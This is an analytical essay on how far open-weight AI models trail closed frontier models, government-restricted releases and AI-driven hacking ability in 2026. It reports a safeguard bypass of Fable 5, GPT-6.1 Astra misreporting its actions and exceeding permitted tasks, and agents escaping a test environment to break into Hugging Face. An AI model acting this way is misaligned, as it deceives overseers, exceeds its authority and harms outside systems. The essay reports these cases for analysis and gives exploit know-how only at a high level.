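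This evidence suggests that public benchmarks make open-weight models look a few months closer to the frontier than they are. However, AISI thinks its own hacking results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because its testers did not tune their set-up to get the best from them. A determined user would, and open weights allow much more tuning than a closed service does. For general work, a lag of about six months seems a safer estimate than four.

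### Is the lag shrinking?

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Jamie Dborin, June 2026) fits a straight line to the lag between open-weight models and the frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reaches zero on the date in the title. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not believe this prediction. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. On the predicted day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind on a related Artificial Analysis index.

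Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company jumps ahead with a new approach, and competitors then work out what it did and catch up. The researchers count three such eras, defined by larger models, models that reason at length before answering, and agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model in each era and conclude that this time halves from one era to the next. It was about 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agent era.

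Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the last figure depends on the starting point. The 4.8-month figure starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which the SemiAnalysis researchers chose because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which came out at about the same time and scored higher on the researchers' tests. If the last era is measured from GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

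Mozilla also expects open-weight models to catch up. Its September 2026 report used time horizons from METR, a research nonprofit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the report found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind and that their time horizon was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about a year. But the same kind of extrapolation failed on 3 December, and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

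Other measurements show a steady or growing lag. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months to four. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and has grown since on both public and private benchmarks. The release-day lags Raschka lists for leading models go up and down: 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Over the long run, the lag seems to fluctuate around three to six months more than it shrinks steadily toward zero.

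Hacking is the most likely exception. AISI measured a clear narrowing there between 2025 and July 2026, but warned that this result can't be used to predict whether future open-weight models will match a more recent leap by closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Z.ai also improved quickly. *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model of that name, reports more than double GLM-5.2's scores on attack-building benchmarks after further training of the same underlying model. Even so, Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months is no shorter than the longest lag AISI found in July. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap widened again, but it gives no sign that open-weight models have kept closing it since April.

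## How much capability is already kept from the public?

Most published estimates of how far open-weight models lag closed ones count from the day a company puts the closed model on general sale. Companies have their models before then, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released several of their strongest first, or only, to customers that they or the US government had approved. Suppose a company has a closed model for two months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the sale begins. The published lag would be four months, even though the open-weight model arrived six months after the company first had the capability.

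### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It said the model had already found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

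In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was withholding a better general-purpose model, not a specialised hacking tool. It attributed the model's skill at finding flaws to a general improvement in programming, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old. Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

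On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to everyone. Fable's main extra safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got just past the filter would still be some distance from anything dangerous. The public therefore got the general ability about two months after the first partners did, but not the hacking ability.

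### The June access order

The US government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for all customers. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

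The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

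If those tests are right, the government cut off foreigners over something anyone could already do with a downloaded model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had got out of Fable 5. A better bypass might have reached the hacking ability that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, which Anthropic ranks above that of all but the most skilled human experts. According to Anthropic, nobody had found such a bypass by 30 June, but the company also thinks no model can be made fully proof against one.

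On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models in exchange for Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners, as Anthropic had planned at its launch, but the company was now coordinating any wider access with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

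### From Mythos Preview to a public download

The dates for this family of models show how much a published lag can leave out.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use a model of this class |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| By early June | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone, with hacking requests blocked; partners, with fewer limits |
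| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals | No customers |
| 26 June | Government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Those organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Everyone, with hacking requests blocked |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with enough chips |

The last row depends on Raschka's measurements. The first closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro on his index was Fable 5.1, which implies that Kimi had passed the original Fable 5. That happened 148 days (just under five months) after Fable 5's release and about seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Raschka's figures start at public release, so they leave out the two months of restricted access.

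The seven-month estimate could be too long or too short. Mythos 5 was an improvement on Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model may have matched Mythos Preview before November. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, Kimi K3 had outscored Fable 5 as early as July. But Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before April to test it and write a 244-page account of the results.

Hacking ability has taken longer to spread, as far as the published scores show. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn browser flaws into attacks. In August, GLM-5.3 still scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on that benchmark in Z.ai's own tests. So four months after the Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview, the strongest open-weight model for this work probably had not caught up with it. The companies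 ran their tests separately and with different set-ups, so a small difference in scores would mean little.

### GPT-5.6 and the White House request

In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. A source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI agreed to the request, and on 26 June it offered the three GPT-5.6 models only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at around 20. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff, reported by The Information, that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

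The Commerce Department cleared the wider release after more tests, and OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July, as Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reported. The restricted preview had lasted 13 days, and OpenAI had spent several weeks testing the safeguards before it began. By the same reasoning as for Fable 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed GPT-5.6 Sol on Raschka's index by 4 November, 131 days after the preview began and 118 days after the public release.

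OpenAI complied but said the procedure should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from security teams and foreign partners. Officials had not yet worked out how the voluntary review under the executive order of 2 June would operate, and companies didn't know which agency was in charge. The Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic by legal order, while the White House had only asked OpenAI.

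Conner (2026), writing on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, published on 13 October, he notes that the administration had still not released the framework, so it was unclear which models the review covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

### Hacking models for approved users

OpenAI and Anthropic still restrict access to the versions they sell for security work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. OpenAI later gave its most thoroughly verified customers GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, which is fine-tuned for security work. In June it began letting approved security firms use its models to protect their clients' systems as well as their own, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more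 capable version of cyber model* (2026).

By August there were two levels of access, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general model for approved defenders. Daybreak Red adds models with extra training for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI compared them on requests for help with tasks such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack:

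| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures measure willingness to help, because Sol refuses most such requests even with the outer filters off. The difference in skill is smaller, and the restricted model isn't always ahead. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at judging the severity of new flaws and on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But Sol did better on the standard version of the harder ExploitBench and on an exercise in finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI rated both models below its "critical" threshold for hacking.

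Anthropic's restricted and public versions resemble each other even more closely. The company's page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. On a set of scientific tasks where Fable's safeguards sometimes intervene, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6. The page also shows that a commercial model can quickly overtake a restricted one. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent, while Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 then scored 76.3 per cent.

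Once an open-weight model reaches the same underlying skill, users can train out its refusals, so a vetting programme protects little except the newest improvement. The closed versions have also become easier to access. Security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens, down from $25 for Mythos Preview in April.

OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber, a later model, to approved security customers. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported in November that the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. Whoever holds the list has a substantial advantage, at least until Mozilla repairs the flaws.

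### GPT-6 Astra and its cancelled successor

Among models already running inside a company, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the clearest dates. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced that internal tests could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. In the same announcement, the company also said it would expand safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. A model at the critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

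OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public 29 days earlier. On 1 September, OpenAI officials said in a briefing that Astra was significantly more capable than Sol, Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Two days later, the company opened Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most powerful hacking features remained limited to a small group of testers.

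OpenAI therefore had the model for at least 27 days before the public did, and certainly longer, since it must have trained the model before testing it. OpenAI says it had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after an earlier security incident.

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. The company did so because, in internal tests, the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* that OpenAI hoped to build later models from the same base. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

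GPT-6.1 Astra has no public scores from independent testers, so nobody can say whether or when an open-weight model matched it. Its cancellation also shows that a more capable model can still be less useful, because a government agency would have the same reasons as a company to distrust an assistant that misreports its actions.

Companies keep other models entirely secret. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders learned of the unreleased model because of the break-in.

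### How long do companies keep models to themselves?

Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that companies test and refine the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini internally for months before releasing them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal standard on the most prestigious mathematics competition, and did not plan to release it for months.

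Delaney and Acharya expect these delays to grow. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its developer if competitors can't use it, and Google has already given its engineers an internal-only coding assistant trained on its own data. Some of the most capable systems might never go on sale. In 2026 the pressure to sell models still appeared stronger than the incentive to withhold them. OpenAI had a "significantly more capable" model within a month of Sol's public release. It announced concerns about the new model but began selling it less than a month later.

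The Astra and Mythos dates suggest adding one to three months to the published lags for general ability. Added to the six-month lag that seems safest for general work, this puts the best public weights seven to nine months behind the best model running inside a company. Epoch AI measures frontier progress at 14 points a year, so one to three months adds roughly 1 to 3.5 points to the 8-point margin between open-weight models and released closed ones. This is a rough estimate from two companies in one unusual year, when security incidents and government requests delayed several releases.

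Outsiders can't do much better, because the companies control almost all the evidence. Independent testers usually get a model only shortly before release. The companies choose which internal results to announce and have a commercial reason to announce impressive ones. Their tests may not be comparable. In Anthropic's table, Mythos 5.2 scores 15 points above GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, but according to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks.

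Even a tester with full access would have trouble saying exactly when a capability first appeared, because training improves a model gradually. Developers also keep adjusting the model during months of testing, so the version they release may be better than the first one that impressed them, or worse at particular tasks because of safeguards. A lag measured from the first internal version would therefore start from a different model than the one the public receives.

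The US government now sees more unreleased capability than other outsiders do. Anthropic has promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with technical staff and computing power for testing them. If other governments lack similar arrangements, the US government is the only one that can estimate how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

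### A state's margin, or a delayed release?

The June order came closest to a state reserving a capability for its own citizens. But in practice it also cut off American customers for two weeks or more, including companies that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software. A government trying to exploit a lead would be unlikely to have started by taking a defensive tool away from its own companies. On 30 June, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The same day, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to resume selling one of them worldwide.

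These cases only delayed the public's access to general ability. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview, Fable 5 came back after less than three weeks, and GPT-6.2 replaced the cancelled Astra in under two months. Everyone outside a small group had to wait, but each delay was shorter than the lag between closed and open-weight models.

Restrictions on hacking ability have lasted longer. Since April there has always been a Mythos model that only approved customers could use, and each time a public model caught up with it, Anthropic had a better one ready. Approved customers can therefore stay ahead of the public indefinitely, even though no single model stays ahead for long. But they are a large and growing group of companies, many of them foreign, and Anthropic and OpenAI decide who joins unless the government intervenes.

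The American government has gained influence over access to AI models. It persuaded one company to delay a release, ordered another to withdraw one, and kept the power to do so again. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. They would have less reason to worry about a model whose weights were already on European computers.

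Washington may also get exclusive use of a model for up to thirty days, because the voluntary review comes before even trusted partners get access. An agency that used that time to search for flaws in a rival's networks would have a brief advantage. Because the administration has kept the framework private, outsiders can't tell whether agencies may use a model for operations during the review or only test it.

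## Does a lead of a few months matter?

On most tests, the best open-weight models trail released closed models by about four to seven months, and companies' unreleased models by somewhat more. A lead of a few months can be enough for a hacking team, which might need a better model for only a weekend. An army reorganising its supply depots around the same model will need years, and its rivals could download something as good long before it finishes.

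### What the months are worth

METR's time horizon is the usual way to translate a lead in months into a difference in capability. METR, a research group, times skilled people on a large set of tasks to measure how difficult each one is, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a twelve-hour horizon may finish a twelve-hour task much faster than a person would, but it will still fail at some much shorter tasks.

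Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that rate, a lead of L months multiplies the horizon by 2^(L/4), so a seven-month lead multiplies it by about 3.4. If an open-weight model had a horizon of twelve hours, a closed model seven months ahead would have one of about forty hours, a full working week.

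Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, so the lag is worth a smaller factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. With a doubling time of four months, the same lag would be worth a factor of 2.1, so people who agree about the lag can still disagree about how much it matters.

The factor may be smaller still for real work, because METR's original tasks had results that a computer could check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that models handle much shorter tasks inside those companies than METR's chart implies. He writes that the length of tasks models could complete with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart's trend would predict.

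OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate of how fast the agents' horizon is growing at lower success rates. In March 2026 its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13 per cent of those that would take four to eight. By November the shares were 46 and 35 per cent, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. The agents completed a larger share of the longer tasks in November than of the shorter ones in March, which suggests that their horizon more than doubled in about eight months. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave the agents, so eight months is best treated as a slow estimate of the doubling time.

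The table shows how many times longer the leader's horizon would be at each of these rates. Nine months is the top of the estimated range for models that companies have not yet released.

| Horizon doubles every | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (METR's original chart) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 5.5 months (Mozilla's fit) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 8 months (slow case) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

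A model with the shorter horizon can still do some of the leader's tasks. In OpenAI's March figures, doubling the length of a task roughly halved the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). If that held generally, a model with half the leader's horizon would succeed a third of the time on tasks that the leader completes half the time. Its user could run it several times and keep a successful attempt, as long as someone could tell which attempts had worked. Repetition helps less when the model fails for the same reason every time. So a lead matters most where success is hard to check or there is only one chance.

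### Finding flaws first

Hackers can benefit from a short lead because a small team can start using a new model the day it arrives and may need only one good flaw. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic publication, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the approved users of Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similarly capable models.

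Mozilla, one of the organisations with early access, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous fourteen months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the better model and the developers' improved techniques for steering models and filtering out false reports. Attackers with the same access could have gathered a similar list of flaws and kept it secret.

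The UK's AI Security Institute regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Once an open-weight model catches up, it is also cheaper to use. On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved reliably, the institute paid about $12.50 per task for Claude and 28 cents for DeepSeek. An attacker could make more than forty attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

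Epoch AI's Firefox study of October 2026 shows how an open-weight model can undo part of the defenders' head start. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so the code that repairs a flaw is visible before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the repair and attack people who still have the old version. Such attacks used to take a lot of time and expertise, but Anthropic then reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs without help. The company's public models could also do this with their safeguards off, though less often.

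In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried the same kind of task with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. They wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model only information that was public on the release date and up to 48 hours to work. For all six, it produced a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

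The figure of about $1,000 per attack excludes most of what the researchers spent. They spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment for the attacks. They spent about as much again on Google's Chrome browser and failed to break into it, but they don't consider this strong evidence that a better model or better instructions would also fail. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. Anthropic's experiment had a different goal and different conditions, so comparing the two success rates doesn't show which model is better.

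The dates matter more than the rates here. In April only approved organisations could use Mythos Preview, but by October anyone could download GLM-5.3. A state that alone had this ability in the spring would have lost its monopoly by the autumn.

Defenders can also lose their advantage while using it. When they find a flaw with a restricted model and publish the repair, attackers can see where to look. Mozilla usually keeps its bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. That helps less if a downloaded model can work out the flaw from the repaired code alone. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but the model needed less than two days.

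### Leads that grow

A lead in AI research could be worth more than its length in months if the better model helps to build the next one. Suppose a developer starts L months ahead of a rival. AI tools multiply its speed of progress by m, while the rival continues at the old speed. After t months the leader has made m × t months' worth of progress, measured at the old speed, and the rival has made t. The lead is then

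lead = L + (m − 1)t.

If the leader starts four months ahead and progresses 1.5 times as fast as its rival for a year, the rival would need another 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 months to reach where the leader is at the end of that year.

This calculation assumes that the multiplier stays constant, that nothing leaks, that the rival can't distil the leader's models, and that the rival gets no help from AI. The last assumption is the least realistic, since open-weight models also write code and run experiments. If the rival's tools multiply its speed by n, the lead becomes L + (m − n)t. With n = 1.25, the lead after a year is seven months of progress at the old speed, which the rival could cover in 5.6 months. If both sides speed up equally, the lead stays at four months of progress, but the rival covers it in less time.

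The lead in this formula grows by the same amount every month. It would compound only if the multiplier rose as the leader's models pulled ahead. If each month of lead added 0.125 to the leader's multiplier, so that a four-month lead again gave 1.5, the lead would grow exponentially, from four months to about eighteen after a year. Nobody has measured a relationship like that, and the multiplier could instead fall as the lead grows if the easy improvements come first or if experiments have to wait for chips.

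The best evidence on the size of m comes from METR, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with wide uncertainty.

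If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress, a developer with AI tools would advance about 1.8 times as fast as a rival without them, and a four-month lead would grow to nearly fourteen months in a year. The lead would grow to about seven months at the bottom of METR's range and 23 at the top. METR warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could speed up other developers, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

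Outsiders can't see some of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) points out that public models alone could also fit a single jump, Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's analysis arrived at about 1.9 only when it included models that Anthropic had not released. A rival judging its position by public releases would underestimate how fast the leader was moving.

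METR compared Anthropic with its own past, however, and Anthropic's lead grows only if it improves faster than its rivals. If open-weight developers had not sped up too, a multiplier of 1.8 would have left their models nearly ten months further behind after a year. The published measurements show nothing close to that, and by Raschka's release-day count the lag was shorter in November 2026 than in January 2025. Unless the companies' advantage has gone into models they haven't released, open-weight developers must have sped up as well, perhaps with their own AI tools or by distilling closed models.

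OpenAI's staff gave a mixed account of how much AI contributes. According to iXBT, the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those writing code for the systems that run finished models. Specialists told the company that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said an agent had suggested important ideas. OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing power. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, the agents add about two-thirds to each person's output, but the answers were guesses about a hypothetical trade.

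Models' weak research judgement may be the main limit on the multiplier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to the original set. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. A developer whose models could choose good research directions as well as carry them out would probably have a much larger multiplier, and its rivals would have less time to notice. For now the evidence supports a modest advantage that competitors partly share.

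### Armies and economies adopt slowly

Most uses of AI depend on many people changing how they work. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied earlier technologies of this kind, such as electricity and computing, in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that these general-purpose technologies raise productivity only as many industries adopt them, which takes decades. In his account, the country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers and suitable institutions to spread the technology, even if another country invented it or leads in the most advanced version. This differs from the common view that a country becomes the leading power by dominating a new industry while it is still young and highly profitable.

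One of his cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in advanced chemistry, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. Electricity spread even more slowly. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and that the share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines before the motors became worthwhile.

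Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They expect the military effects of general-purpose technologies to be broad and delayed, and to favour countries with a strong civilian industry to draw on. If an army needs ten years to absorb AI, a four-month lead is about 3 per cent of that time. A slow army could even fall behind the public. Suppose a ministry builds a logistics system around a secret model that is four months ahead of open ones, takes three years to put it into service and never updates the model. When the system enters service, an equally good model will have been available for anyone to download for 32 months.

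Surveys from 2026 suggest that model quality is often not what holds users back. In Mozilla's survey, developers got open-weight models into working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the report attributes this more to missing tools than to weak models. Of 1,411 developers asked about their difficulties with open models, 27 per cent named the cost of computing and infrastructure, 26 per cent named security, privacy or legal compliance, and only 17 per cent said that the models didn't perform well enough. Mozilla promotes open models, so its explanation suits its interests, but the developers' answers are consistent with it.

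AI may be adopted faster than past technologies, because software can spread much faster than factory machinery and users can change models quickly once the rest of their system is in place. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, Google had received the most requests for 51 weeks when DeepSeek overtook it in August 2026. Quick switching helps the country that is behind in models at least as much as the leader, because a ministry that has already trained its staff and connected its databases can replace an old model with a better one as soon as somebody publishes it.

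Ding's argument is weakest for work that a few specialists can do. An intelligence agency doesn't have to retrain a country's workforce to search a foreign network for flaws, and an AI company can give its newest model to its own researchers months before anybody else has it. A secret lead of the same length is therefore more valuable to those organisations than to a finance ministry or an army's supply corps.

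### Findings can outlast the lead

A finding can stay secret after the public has an equally good model, because a rival still has to think of looking for it. Suppose a state finds a software flaw with a model seven months ahead of the public ones, and that once those catch up, rivals have a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw each month. The state would keep its secret for an average of 27 months, seven before the public models catch up and 20 after, unless the software's owner repaired the flaw first. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and the chance could be much higher for software that many people study.

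Repairs usually end such secrets sooner. The Firefox bug in CryptoSlate's headline had survived for twenty years, but Mozilla could repair it within weeks once it knew. Encryption takes far longer to replace, because banks, governments and equipment makers all have to change together. In 2024 the US government published standards for encryption that should resist quantum computers, and companies have only recently begun to use them. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in the most important systems, until 2031 to protect those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the change. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

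Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new quantum-proof encryption standards. It presented the work at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 2026, before publishing it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. Word leaked out over a holiday weekend, and the company published four papers on 30 November. The attack needs a quantum computer and beats older methods only with keys much larger than anyone uses, according to an Anthropic statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026).

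The discovery behind the NSA's warning of 2 December is still secret. A US official said it was different from Anthropic's, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, and declined to name the companies that had reported it. The NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods it had not approved, but it didn't say in its guidance that any of them is broken.

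It's unclear how much keeping the encryption weakness secret is worth, because nobody outside can tell whether an open-weight model could also find it. If one could, the details would stay secret only until somebody asked it the right question. In a joint statement, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Apple backed the US government's call to upgrade encryption (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). Upgrading reduces what an American agency could gain by keeping the weakness for its own use, since foreign banks and ministries can adopt the same stronger encryption.

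## What do released weights reveal about how a model was trained?

A training method, like a discovery made with a model, can stay secret after the model has lost its lead. The method includes the choice of data, the order of the training stages and the way the developer scores the model's answers. How much of it an outsider can work out depends partly on what the developer publishes alongside the weights.

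### What developers publish and what they keep

A typical open-weight release is a folder of files, the largest of which hold the weights. A small configuration file describes the architecture (the number of layers and how they connect). Software needs this file to run the weights. The folder also contains the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments the model reads. Developers usually add a licence and some inference code, and often a technical report.

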